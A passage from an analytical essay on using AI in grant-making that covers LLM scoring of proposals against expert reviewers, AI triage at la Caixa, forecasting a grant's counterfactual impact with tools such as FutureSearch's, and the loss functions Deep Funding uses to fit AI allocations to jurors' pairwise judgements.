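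Oddly, giving the models the main text didn't help. A human reviewer who scored proposals equally well without reading them would presumably be judging something other than the quality of the plan. Sandström and Thelwall call the models' scores "pattern-based guesses" and suggest that LLMs may pick up on topics or methods that experts in a field tend to like. The models' scores also agreed more with one another (0.34) than with the experts' scores (0.22), so a funder who consults three models should not count them as three independent opinions.

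Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, found much stronger agreement at the Spallation Neutron Source, a US physics facility where scientists apply for time on an instrument. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google, compare every pair of proposals for the same instrument in the same round, instead of scoring proposals one by one. They then converted the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each proposal a strength s and assumes that proposal i beats proposal j with probability sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ). A proposal with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four.

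Across three instruments and 20 rounds, the correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and was typically about 0.6. Comparing one pair cost about half a cent, while the researchers estimated that one human review cost $55. The foundation's 240 applications form 28,680 pairs, which would cost about $130 to compare if the applications were as short as those in the study.

It is hard to tell why the agreement was so much better. Gemini is a stronger model than Gemma and was given the whole proposal. Comparing pairs may also suit LLMs better than scoring, because it forces them to choose. But proposals for the same instrument are similar, which should make them easier to compare than, say, a lead-testing programme and a campaign for a ban on leaded paint. The method also inflated the agreement a little, because the researchers used the human score to break ties in the AI's ranking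 and the AI's score to break ties in the human ranking.

None of these studies used the strongest models of 2026, which would probably do better, especially with complete applications. It is uncertain how much better, partly because experts disagree so much that even an excellent judge could not agree closely with each of them. Suppose each UK reviewer's score combines a view that all reviewers share with an independent error. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, each correlates with the shared view at √0.24, or about 0.49. An AI that captured the shared view perfectly would therefore correlate at only about 0.49 with a single reviewer.

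On the same assumptions, Gemma's correlation with the shared view is a little under 0.4. Averaging its score with one reviewer's would give a correlation of about 0.56, compared with 0.62 for two reviewers, so adding this modest model to a single reviewer would bring slightly more than half the benefit of adding a second person. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that an LLM could replace one reviewer at the first stage, which seems sensible for a funder who struggles to find reviewers. It would be less attractive if the model's errors all went against the same kind of applicant, and the calculation assumes they don't.

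### What a correlation of 0.26 is worth

A trustee who wants to know how many good projects she would lose learns little from a correlation, because the number also depends on how many applications the AI rejects. The table below shows what happens to the applications in the experts' top tenth, assuming that the experts' and the AI's scores follow a joint normal distribution.

| Correlation | Lost if the AI rejects its bottom sixth | Lost if the AI rejects its bottom half | Also in the AI's top tenth |
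|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (chance) | 17% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.26 | 7% | 32% | 20% |
| 0.6 | under 1% | 10% | 39% |

Of the foundation's 240 applications, 24 are in its experts' top tenth. If the foundation rejected 40 applications at random, it would lose four of these 24 on average. If it instead rejected the 40 ranked lowest by an AI with a correlation of 0.26, it would lose about 1.7. This loss may be acceptable in exchange for 40 fewer full reviews, and a quick human check could reduce it further.

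If the same AI rejected half the applications, the foundation would lose nearly eight of the 24 that its experts rated most highly. If the foundation used the AI to pick the winners, it would miss four-fifths of those 24. A weak correlation is therefore much more useful for removing a few of the lowest-scoring applications than for choosing the best ones. These figures assume that the experts' top tenth is correct, which overstates the experts' accuracy.

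### Triage at la Caixa

*AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the "la Caixa" Foundation uses AI to prescreen applications. The foundation's main health research programme offers grants of up to €1 million and funds about one application in 15 or 20. A weak correlation is useful at roughly that rejection rate.

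The foundation trained three fairly small language models on the full text of past proposals and the scores, from 1 to 8, that peer reviewers had given them. Each model learned, without a rubric, to sort proposals into three classes. In 2023, the bottom class was for scores below 5.54 and the top class for scores above 6.19. The system flags a proposal for rejection only if all three models put it in the bottom class.

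Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then look at each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it, it goes to peer review as usual. The figures for 2025 come from Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

| Round | Applications | Flagged | Rescued | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
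| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

In 2025, the human checkers let through 38% of the proposals that the models had flagged. The rule is to let a proposal through on any reasonable doubt, so 38% is not the models' error rate. Of the 35 proposals that the checkers let through in 2023, only one reached the interviews, and it did not win a grant.

The 2022 trial is the best evidence about wrongful rejections. The foundation ran the system alongside its normal process without acting on the results, and one of the 86 proposals the system would have rejected won a grant. At a success rate of 5%, 86 proposals picked at random would have included about four winners, so the system seems to have done better than chance, although the numbers are small.

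Since 2023 the foundation has acted on the system's rejections, so it no longer learns how the rejected proposals would have fared. It could find out by sending a small random sample of them to full peer review each year. This would take some reviewing time, but without it a decline in the system's accuracy could go unnoticed for years.

When the foundation showed the trial results to the evaluators who did the checking, they worried that the models would learn the prejudices of the small group of people who review for the programme year after year. They also doubted that they could read a proposal neutrally after hearing that an algorithm had rejected it. The foundation replied that checkers should rescue a proposal when in doubt, because a mistaken rescue leads to one more review while a mistaken rejection can lose a valuable project.

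They also worried about the successful project that the system would have rejected. The models compare each proposal with earlier ones and may mistake an unusual idea for a weak one. The foundation answered that the human checkers should catch such cases. But this project was very different from those that normally succeed, and both checkers had agreed to reject it.

Many evaluators also questioned whether the system was worth using. The whole selection process costs about 3% of the programme's funds, and in 2025 the system spared reviewers 11% of the applications. Even if peer review accounted for the entire cost, the saving would be about 0.3% of the funds. But the foundation mainly wants to reduce the work of reviewers, who are hard to find, and the system does so modestly.

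### Stricter screening

*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of checking whether 959 proposals fitted an Indian government funding call. A committee had already chosen 323 of them for peer review. An LLM-based system kept only 148 of those 323, while a simple method based on hand-picked keywords kept 255.

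Part of the difference is that the LLM system was stricter. The researchers had added rules that excluded any proposal containing certain phrases, and the system let through only 244 proposals, compared with 370 for the keywords. The system also read only the proposals' objectives. Since the paper doesn't name the model, the result is little evidence of what a current LLM could do.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge triage. The LLM system made the same decision as the committee on 72% of the proposals, but a system that rejected everything would have scored 66%, because the committee turned down most proposals. A funder should instead ask for recall, the share of good proposals that the system keeps. Recall was 46% for the LLM and 79% for the keywords.

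In Britain, CRANE, a network of cybersecurity researchers that UKRI supports, used AI to reject half the proposals in a 2026 funding call without anyone reading them or checking the rejections, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). CRANE (2026) had warned applicants in its call for proposals that it might use AI "in initial assessment of proposals", but had also said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that a panel would make the final ranking decisions. After academics protested, the network promised to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

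If CRANE's tool agreed with experts about as well as Gemma 3 27B did, it would have cut about a third of the proposals in the experts' top tenth. The call had at most about £580,000 to give away, in grants of up to £50,000. For grants this small, the cost of expert review matters, and Thelwall and colleagues suggest that funders might sometimes accept an AI's decision on its own. But a funder who does this should say so in advance and, preferably, reject far fewer than half of the proposals this way.

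### No correct answer to compare with

All of these comparisons treat the experts' scores as the standard, but nobody knows how good the experts are. Reviewers' scores for the same proposals commonly correlate at only 0.2 to 0.4, according to the research that Sandström and Thelwall summarise. They attribute the disagreement less to incompetence than to reviewers weighing originality, feasibility and the applicant's record differently. An AI whose scores correlate weakly with the experts' might therefore be either a poor judge or a good one with different priorities.

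La Caixa's figures show how uncertain expert rankings can be. In its 2020 round, proposals that reached the interviews moved by an average of 3.79 places, in lists of 12, between the written reviews and the interview panel's ranking. Two unrelated rankings of 12 proposals would differ by an average of 3.97 places. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues take the movement as a sign of how much the interviews matter, and the interviews may have revealed a great deal that the written reviews had missed. Or perhaps the finalists were so close in quality that neither stage could reliably separate them.

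A funder could instead judge the AI by how the projects turn out, but that takes years, and a good project can fail through bad luck. Ding and colleagues used publications as the outcome, and neither the human nor the AI ranking clearly identified the proposals that would produce more of them. They could only check accepted proposals, because the rejected ones never received instrument time.

An AI that perfectly matched the reviewers of the Swedish applications would also have matched their prejudice, so agreement should not be treated as the goal. Wennerås and Wold used these applications in a 1997 study of sexism in peer review, which found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores.

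This risk is greatest when a funder trains a model on past awards. La Caixa's models are given no personal information about applicants, and the foundation found no evidence of systematic bias by gender or geography, among other things, in its earlier reviews. But a model can still learn from a proposal's style or topic. If past reviewers marked down proposals in awkward English, for instance, a model can learn to do the same without any personal information about the applicants.

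The system's errors can also reinforce themselves. La Caixa retrains its models every year and plans to count proposals the system has rejected as further examples of weak ones, even though peer reviewers never scored them. If a model wrongly rejects an unusual kind of project this year, next year's model will be trained on more examples that count against that kind of project. The human checkers are the only safeguard, and they see each proposal only briefly.

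*AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes how the same thing can happen without any AI. In its example, one researcher wants to study how AI-driven news serves speakers of a small language, and another proposes a similar project in English. The English project has data and preliminary results, so a panel can reasonably call it more feasible. But if panels always choose on this basis, nobody will ever collect data on the small language. The lead-poisoning foundation could make the same mistake with countries that have never surveyed lead levels in children's blood. An AI that learned from the foundation's past grants would apply the preference more consistently than any panel, and those countries might never receive a grant.

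Thelwall and colleagues consider it undesirable to replace human experts entirely with AI, citing Sikimić's 2025 article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*. One of their worries is that experts can respond to a new problem, such as an emerging virus, or protect the variety of a field, whereas a model trained on older texts may not. I would add that a funder who notices a new problem can partly make up for this by telling the model about it.

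AI may also help to uncover bias in human review. Yu and colleagues describe experiments that the Missouri Foundation for Health worked on with AI PRIORI, aimed at a fairer review process. One problem they mention is that some funders don't check for inconsistencies between reviewers. A foundation could have an LLM score old applications and then look closely at those where the model and the reviewers disagreed most. If many of these came from the same kind of applicant, either the model or the reviewers would have a problem, and people could read the applications to find out which.

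### Drawing lots

If neither experts nor AI can reliably identify the better applications, a funder could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the applications that fall below a set standard and the funder picks at random among the rest. Some research funders already do this. La Caixa's evaluators suggested a lottery as a cheaper and fairer alternative to the AI, but the foundation declined because about 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature.

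Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, argue that AI-assisted writing strengthens the case for awarding grants by lottery, because small differences between scores mean little once every proposal reads well. A lottery is then an honest way to choose among the many proposals that look excellent.

The main objection to a lottery is that it ignores available information. Thelwall and colleagues point out that if an AI's scores agree with the experts' at all, using those scores should fund better proposals on average than a random draw. Sandström and Thelwall suggest using LLM scores to break ties between applications that a committee cannot separate. They think this could be quicker than leaving the choice to the committee, and at least as fair.

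However, the gain is likely to be very small. The consultancy Technopolis Group observes in *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding* (2026) that the decisive choices in a competitive call are often between applications with middling scores. Suppose the foundation has 40 applications above its standard and can fund 20. The closest comparison is with the UK panels, which scored only shortlisted applications. The model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.17. At that correlation, funding the AI's top 20 instead of drawing lots would raise the winners' average panel score by about 0.13 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the panels' scale from 0 to 10.

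For close calls, a lottery seems the better choice until a funder has evidence that her AI does considerably better than the models in these tests. A gain of a tenth of a point may still be worth having if it has no drawbacks, but an AI that breaks ties will tend to favour the same kinds of applicant every time, whereas a lottery gives everyone who meets the standard the same chance. The funder can still use the AI to help find the weakest applications.

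Unlike scoring, a lottery also lets the foundation estimate how much difference its grants made. The winners and losers of a fair draw differ only by chance, so the foundation can follow both groups for a few years and compare their results.

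## Forecasting what a grant will achieve

An AI adviser can predict what a project will achieve, rather than what reviewers would think of the application. The foundation names a result that anyone can check and sets a deadline for it, such as a country banning lead paint by the end of 2028. The adviser researches the project and estimates the probability that the result will happen by then. After the deadline, the foundation looks up what happened and scores the forecast.

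A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, proposed that human reviewers predict the probability and value of a project's possible outcomes, because they otherwise tend to judge risk and promise separately without stating how they combine the two. Its *Predicting Progress* suggests that US science agencies try this as a short, non-binding addition to ordinary review panels. A foundation could test an AI adviser in the same way, by recording its forecasts without acting on them.

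### The difference a grant makes

A high chance of success is not in itself a reason to fund a project, because the project might succeed anyway. What matters is the grant's counterfactual impact, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Per dollar, this is

counterfactual cost-effectiveness = (probability with the grant − probability without it) × benefit / cost.

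Suppose projects X and Y each need $100,000, and the foundation values success in either at $1 million. A grant would raise X's chance of success from 70% to 80%, and Y's from 5% to 30%. The expected benefit per dollar is (0.80 − 0.70) × $1,000,000 / $100,000 = $1 for X and $2.50 for Y. Y is the better grant because the money raises its chance of success more, even though it would still probably fail.

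The forecast of what would happen without the grant has to include money from other funders. If another foundation would probably pay for Y, Y's chance of success without our foundation's grant might be 28%, and the gain shrinks to two points. The grant would then mostly free up the other foundation's money, and its value would depend on what that foundation did with it.

### FutureSearch's 18 proposals

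In *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* (2026), FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecaster, applied this approach to real proposals. It chose 18 AI safety projects that were seeking money at the end of July 2026, with funding goals from $50,000 to $2.9 million. For each project, it forecast the same outcome if a donor gave nothing, part of the remaining goal, or all of it. The forecaster ran an average of 78 searches and read an average of 39 pages per proposal. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

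FutureSearch wanted an outcome that would suit most of the projects and that outsiders could check. It chose uptake, which meant that by the end of 2028 a named outside actor would take a publicly documented action that required substantial commitment and relied on the project's new work. It adapted this definition to each project. For ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 250 sitting parliamentarians outside the United States had to appear on its public statements. FutureSearch acknowledges that uptake is not the same as impact.

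The wording of the question also matters. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* explains that a donor's decision to fund a project is itself evidence that the project is good, so a forecaster who imagines that the project is funded may raise the probability because of that evidence rather than because of what the money would do. The tool therefore researches the three donations together and estimates what the donor's choice would cause, including how other funders would respond.

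The table gives eight of the results. The last column divides the gain by the size of the donation.

| Proposal | Full donation | Chance with $0 | Chance with full donation | Gain in points | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1m | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
| Evitable | $1.49m | 57% | 83% | 26 | 1.7 |
| Token taxes | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 21 | 5.7 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | $2.47m | 11% | 27% | 16 | 0.6 |
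| Transluce | $1.96m | 21% | 31% | 10 | 0.5 |
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20 |
| Forethought | $2.9m | 12% | 21% | 9 | 0.3 |
| Tarbell Center | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 | 1.8 |

The Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, resembles project X. Its outcome was the most likely of all 18 without a donation, and the money would hardly change that probability. A donation raises the probability of success most for ControlAI, but AI Safety Camp gains over six times as much per dollar. That doesn't necessarily make AI Safety Camp the better grant, because the forecasts give only probabilities and the donor still has to judge how much each outcome is worth. AI Safety Camp's outcome is only that outside organisations adopt two of its outputs. A donor who thinks ControlAI's outcome, 250 parliamentary signatures, is worth ten times as much should prefer ControlAI.

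The forecasts can also help a donor decide how much to give. The first $250,000 would raise ControlAI's chance by 15 percentage points, or 6 per $100,000. The remaining $750,000 would add 16 points, or about 2 per $100,000, so a donor might do better to give ControlAI only $250,000 and spend the rest elsewhere.

But the gains depend heavily on the target FutureSearch chose. By its count, ControlAI already had 120 to 130 qualifying signatures and needed about four more a month. If the target had been 150, ControlAI would very likely have reached it with or without the donation, and its gain would have been close to zero. Forecasting the number of signatures avoids this problem. FutureSearch's reasoning includes an estimate that $250,000 would bring 25 to 45 more.

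The Transluce forecast has another weakness, because its outcome requires two leading AI companies or government institutes to document that they used Transluce's tools in official evaluations of AI models. According to FutureSearch, money would help mainly by letting Transluce push for fuller disclosure, making existing private use public. Much of the ten-point gain would therefore come from better records of the tools' use, which may have some value but is not what most donors would think they were paying for.

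### When the forecasts can be checked

FutureSearch's forecasts will not resolve until the end of 2028, so there is no direct evidence yet of their accuracy. Even then, the results will show what happened either with a grant or without it, but not both. If ControlAI receives $1 million and reaches 250 signatures, nobody will see whether it would have done so without the money.

Together, the 18 forecasts imply about 5.9 successes if the donor gives nothing and 8.5 if she meets every goal in full. Meeting every goal would cost nearly $16 million, or about $6 million for each additional success. If the outcomes are independent, chance alone would typically move the total by almost two, so the results could reveal little about whether her money made a difference. A total of seven, for example, would fit either forecast.

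A funder could learn more by comparing the success rates of winners and losers in the kind of lottery described in the previous section. But if grants raise the chance of success from about 33% to 47%, the average in FutureSearch's forecasts, she would need roughly 180 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few foundations make that many similar grants in a year, but several could pool their results.

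Until then, we can roughly check a forecast by seeing whether a second forecaster agrees. FutureSearch gave Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, the same background and instructions for three of the proposals. Claude put Transluce's chances without a donation at 25%, close to FutureSearch's 21%. But it put ControlAI's at 55%, compared with FutureSearch's 39%, partly because it accepted the group's own count of its supporters. It also gave the GPAI Policy Lab, which is developing ways to prove how an AI model was trained, 28%, compared with FutureSearch's 11%.

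Claude found two facts that help the lab's case and that FutureSearch's forecaster had missed. The lab's head sits on the scientific panel that advises the EU on its AI law, and enforcement of the relevant rules began in August 2026. The two forecasts differ by 17 points, slightly more than the 16 points that $2.47 million would add. An error that shifts the forecasts with and without the grant equally would not change the estimated gain, but missing facts about demand for the lab's work could easily change it.

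### How accurate AI forecasters are

The best AI systems are about as accurate as the best people on ordinary questions about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems are statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline.

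That objection does not apply to the contests on Metaculus, a forecasting website, where people and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

FutureSearch has also tested its forecaster on 2,386 questions whose answers were already known, using a frozen copy of the web. FutureSearch reports a Brier score of 0.112 on the yes-or-no questions. Across all the questions, the forecaster beat the best single-model agent in the comparison by only 0.010, and FutureSearch left out the newest models at full effort because they cost too much to run. *AI forecasting in 2026* advises caution about such tests because information about the outcome can leak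 into them. The questions were also not about what grants achieved.

Grant decisions need a harder kind of forecast, one that predicts how an outcome changes when somebody acts. Conditional questions ask what will happen if something else happens first. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these questions about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had since improved but still trailed top superforecasters.

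Researchers can test this in a simulated world, which they can run repeatedly with one thing changed. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models a report on such a world and compared their forecasts with 1,000 replays. In a strategy game, the researchers revealed one fact about the future and asked the models to update their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but by the wrong amount, and on average the forecasts became no more accurate. A funder comparing grants needs to know how much each one would help, since nearly every grant helps its project to some degree.

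The models did better in a simulated epidemic, where they forecast infections after a vaccination campaign. All 23 models in the analysis beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models did better. This task is closer to a grant decision, but the researchers told the models that the vaccine cut the risk of infection per exposure by 95%, and grant applications seldom include such a reliable figure. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results probably understate what a careful AI forecaster can do.

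Forecasts are particularly poor for unlikely outcomes. In a simulated city, rare events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. If a grant would raise a project's chance of success from 1% to 2%, but the adviser forecasts 6% without the grant and 10% with it, the adviser overestimates the grant's effect by a factor of four.

Forecasts also seem weaker in fast-changing fields. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models made worse forecasts when growth was accelerating and might suddenly end. Alexander notes that human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, the field of all 18 of FutureSearch's proposals. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did.

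Another difficulty is that applications consist largely of plans. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026), expert human forecasters judged that leading AI agents' main strategic failings were in assessing leaders' incentives and whether those leaders would follow through on stated plans.

### Judging the research behind a forecast

A forecast for a lead-testing programme is only as good as the studies it relies on, so an adviser also has to recognise weak research. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate economics and social science papers in public, has tested how well models do this. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5 Pro's ratings of 45 papers with those of human evaluators who were given the same instructions.

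After an adjustment for the number of evaluators, the model's overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.44 with a single expert's, compared with 0.43 between two experts. This is much closer agreement than the UK grant tests found, but the sample is small, and the figure for the experts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.66. The model also rated papers 6.4 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave less extreme ratings to very good and very bad papers. The ordinary correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, was 0.34 between the model and an expert and 0.57 between two experts.

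The model's written criticisms varied more, covering nearly everything the experts found on some papers but missing important problems on others. The Unjournal's *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation* describes a paper on forest regrowth that the experts placed at the 50th percentile and the model at the 87th. The experts worried mainly that the paper's prediction method used information from the same period it was meant to predict. The model's criticism was more general, about whether the results would apply elsewhere, yet GPT-5 Pro itself rated this a 75% match when comparing the two sets of criticisms.

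An Unjournal evaluation costs about $1,700, while a model's costs a few dollars. A foundation could therefore have an AI check every study that an applicant cites and pay experts to read the few on which a large grant depends. The Unjournal's evaluators and the models also predict what level of journal will publish each paper. Klotzbücher and colleagues leave it to future work to compare these predictions with the actual journals, which would test the evaluators and the models against publication outcomes rather than each other's opinions.

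### What a forecast leaves out

Some benefits arrive too late to be used in scoring a forecast. A child who avoids lead poisoning may do better at school and earn more decades later, but a forecast that resolves in 2028 can only cover an early sign, such as a new law or a fall in blood lead levels. Other benefits are hard to turn into a forecasting question. FutureSearch excluded proposals that didn't fit its measure of uptake, such as the community space Mox. That was sensible for a demonstration, but a funder who considers only projects that are easy to forecast would never support a place like Mox.

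A forecast also omits harms that the question doesn't cover. A testing programme could reach its target while landlords evict the families who report lead in their homes. A charity could meet its goal while its director misuses the money. FutureSearch warns that its forecaster gives too little attention to red flags that barely affect the probability. A funder could add separate questions about the worst plausible results, such as whether a regulator will open an investigation within two years.

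The most serious gap is private information. FutureSearch made its forecasts without contacting the applicants. A former colleague might know that the founder is about to leave, or another funder might have turned the project down after visiting it. People rarely publish such things, partly out of kindness and partly for fear of a lawsuit.

This creates adverse selection, in which better-informed buyers take the good options and leave the worse ones for everyone else. Suppose 50 good and 50 poor projects look the same on the web, and a well-connected funder supports 40 of the good ones and 10 of the poor ones. Only 10 of the 50 projects left are good, so a donor whose adviser reads only the web has a one-in-five chance of picking a good one, when she thinks the chance is one in two. Projects can also remain unfunded for reasons unrelated to quality, such as being new or working on an unfashionable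 problem, so she should ask who else has considered a project and what they decided rather than reject every unfunded one.

Donors can give the tool private information. FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision* describes one field for information that isn't on the web and another for assumptions, such as whether another funder would step in. The published forecasts used no private information. A foundation that wants to rely on forecasts should fill in these fields after making its usual calls, though it may first need its contacts' permission to share what they said.

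### Applicants with a thin online record

A forecaster that relies on web research favours organisations with a lot of material online. An established charity in London may have annual reports, press coverage and published evaluations, while a group that tests cooking pots for lead in rural Bangladesh may have only a Facebook page in Bengali, even if every health worker in the district knows it. If the forecaster finds nothing about the group, it has to estimate from how small, unknown groups usually do, and will probably give this one a low chance of success however good it is.

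The choice of outcome can add to the group's disadvantage. FutureSearch counts only actions documented in public records, so if a district hospital adopts the group's test but never writes about it, FutureSearch counts the project as a failure. When forecasts like these guide funding, the London charity receives more money and spends some of it on more reports, which widens the gap between its records and the group's.

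But foundations already favour organisations they know, and AI makes it much cheaper to research others. At FutureSearch's price of about $3 per proposal, the lead-poisoning foundation could research all 240 eligible applicants for less than $800. An adviser that reads Bengali might find a group that programme officers would have missed.

AI makes existing evidence easier to find, which helps little-known groups that have some, but it cannot find evidence that nobody has put online. The foundation could run each forecast twice, once from the web alone and once with documents from the applicant and notes from a call to a local partner. If the second forecast is much higher for small groups, the first was probably too low because of their thin record. The foundation should then make those calls before it rejects any applicant, and the money it saves on research could help pay for them.

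## Fitting AI allocations to the judgements of a human jury

A forecast may take years to check, but a funder can check an AI's division of her budget much sooner by having people judge a small sample of the choices behind it. Deep Funding, which pays for open-source software, works this way. Competing AI models each propose a division of the money, human jurors compare some of the projects, and the proposal that best fits the jurors' comparisons determines the payments.

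The projects all support Ethereum, a public network that runs a cryptocurrency and other financial software. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, set out the approach in a February 2025 essay, *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. People can judge well but lack the time to make thousands of funding decisions carefully. A single AI could make them all, but whoever chose it would control the money, and anyone seeking funds would know which system to fool. Buterin therefore prefers a contest in which anyone can enter a model and a human jury decides which one to follow. If one model has a blind spot, its rivals may not, and their developers gain by avoiding it.

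This argument assumes that the models differ. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, bobs, an entrant in a later Deep Funding contest, compared past entries on the items whose answers the organisers had not published. The entries typically correlated with each other at about 0.99, because most entrants had made small changes to the same public figures.

### From a graph to a payment

Deep Funding starts with a dependency graph, a map of which software relies on which. Ethereum is at the top, its core projects come next, and below each core project are the components it uses. The full graph has about 40,000 links, according to Gitcoin, which runs grant rounds for Ethereum software.

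Each link has a weight. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta explain in *Deep Funding* that a weight of 0.2 on the link from X to Y means Y deserves 20% of the credit for X. Each core project also has an originality score, the share of the credit its own work deserves. They suggest 0.8 for Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, which relies on little else, and 0.2 for the Brave browser, which is built on Google's Chromium.

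Suppose a round has $350,000 to give away, and go-ethereum, a program that many of the network's computers run, has a weight of 10% and an originality score of 80%. Go-ethereum receives $35,000, keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 on to its components. Some of that $7,000 may reach people who maintain a small, widely used but little-noticed piece of code and would never have applied for a grant.

Nobody could judge 40,000 links by hand, so the jurors judge a sample. Each juror sees two projects, picks the one more valuable to Ethereum and says how many times as valuable it is. The model that best fits the jurors' answers then sets all the weights, including those for links that no juror judged.

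A 2025 trial covered only the top level, with 45 core projects, and drew 30 competing entries. David Gasquez, a data scientist, built the winning model. Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding* shows how the model's weights became a payout list that any donor can use.

### The fitting rule

If a juror says that project i is worth m times as much as project j, the two projects' weights should satisfy ln wᵢ − ln wⱼ = ln m. Using logs means that "five times as much" and "a fifth as much" are equally far from a tie. Since jurors contradict one another, no set of weights satisfies every comparison. The simplest rule, least squares, chooses the weights that minimise

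Σ (ln wᵢ − ln wⱼ − ln mᵢⱼ)²,

where the sum covers all the comparisons, and then scales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose the jurors say that A is worth 5 times as much as B, B is worth 5 times as much as C, and A is worth 5 times as much as C. These answers conflict, because the first two imply that A is worth 25 times as much as C. If u is ln(A/B) and v is ln(B/C), the rule minimises

(u − ln 5)² + (v − ln 5)² + (u + v − ln 5)².

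The minimum is at u = v = ⅔ ln 5. A is therefore worth 5^(2/3), or about 2.9, times as much as B, and B is worth about 2.9 times as much as C, so A is worth about 8.5 times as much as C. The shares are about 69%, 23% and 8%. If the lead-poisoning foundation divided its $3 million this way, A would get $2.06 million, B $700,000 and C $240,000.

The jurors judged only how much the projects are worth, and a project worth 8.5 times as much as another shouldn't necessarily get 8.5 times the money. If project A could spend only $1 million well, the rest of its share would do more good elsewhere. Paying in proportion to value makes most sense as a reward for work already done, which is largely what Deep Funding offers.

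The choice of rule can also change the shares a great deal. Suppose three jurors compare two projects. Two say the better one is worth twice as much as the other, and the third says 999 times as much. Least squares averages the logs of these multiples, which gives a multiple of about 16 and a 94% share for the better project. Huber loss, a common alternative, squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. If it switches from one treatment to the other at an error of 1 on the log scale, the multiple is 3.3 and the share is 77%.

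Yeung and colleagues used least squares for the trial contest and Huber loss for a betting market that ran alongside it, so the same comparisons could produce two different sets of correct answers. In notes also titled *Deep Funding*, Gasquez complains that the choice of loss function strongly affects who gets paid and nobody has a clear process for making it. In the trial, Huber loss gave 30% of the total to one project, the collection of formal proposals for changing Ethereum, and jurors did not find this reasonable. A funder should probably choose the loss function before seeing any comparisons.

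### What the jurors' answers look like

Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons. Thirty of them made 402 comparisons among 35 core projects, and the other 21 made 209 comparisons among 144 lesser dependencies. When two jurors judged the same pair, they picked the same winner 63% of the time for core projects and 89% for lesser dependencies, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

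The 89% is encouraging, but those questions were easier because the lesser dependencies ranged from essential libraries to minor scripting tools. The core comparisons matter more because they divide the whole budget, while the others divide only what the core projects pass on. The 63% also comes from just 60 pairs, so the true figure could be from about 50% to 75%. More thought from jurors might not help much. They typically spent about three minutes on a core pair, and those who took longer gave multiples of similar size.

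Allan Niemerg, who took over the collection of jury data, analysed a slightly larger set of about 650 comparisons. In *Lessons from Building Verdict* he reports that jurors stated a median multiple of 5, but the fitted weights implied a median of only 1.8. He concludes that jurors exaggerate differences by a factor of about three.

Some of them probably do, but disagreement alone could explain much of the gap. Suppose every juror gives a multiple of 5, but three-quarters of them favour A and the rest favour B. Two random jurors would then agree about 63% of the time, as in the trial. The opposing answers partly cancel out, so the fitted multiple is the square root of 5, or about 2.2, even if 5 is each juror's honest view. Giving jurors a better sense of scale would not make them agree about which project is better.

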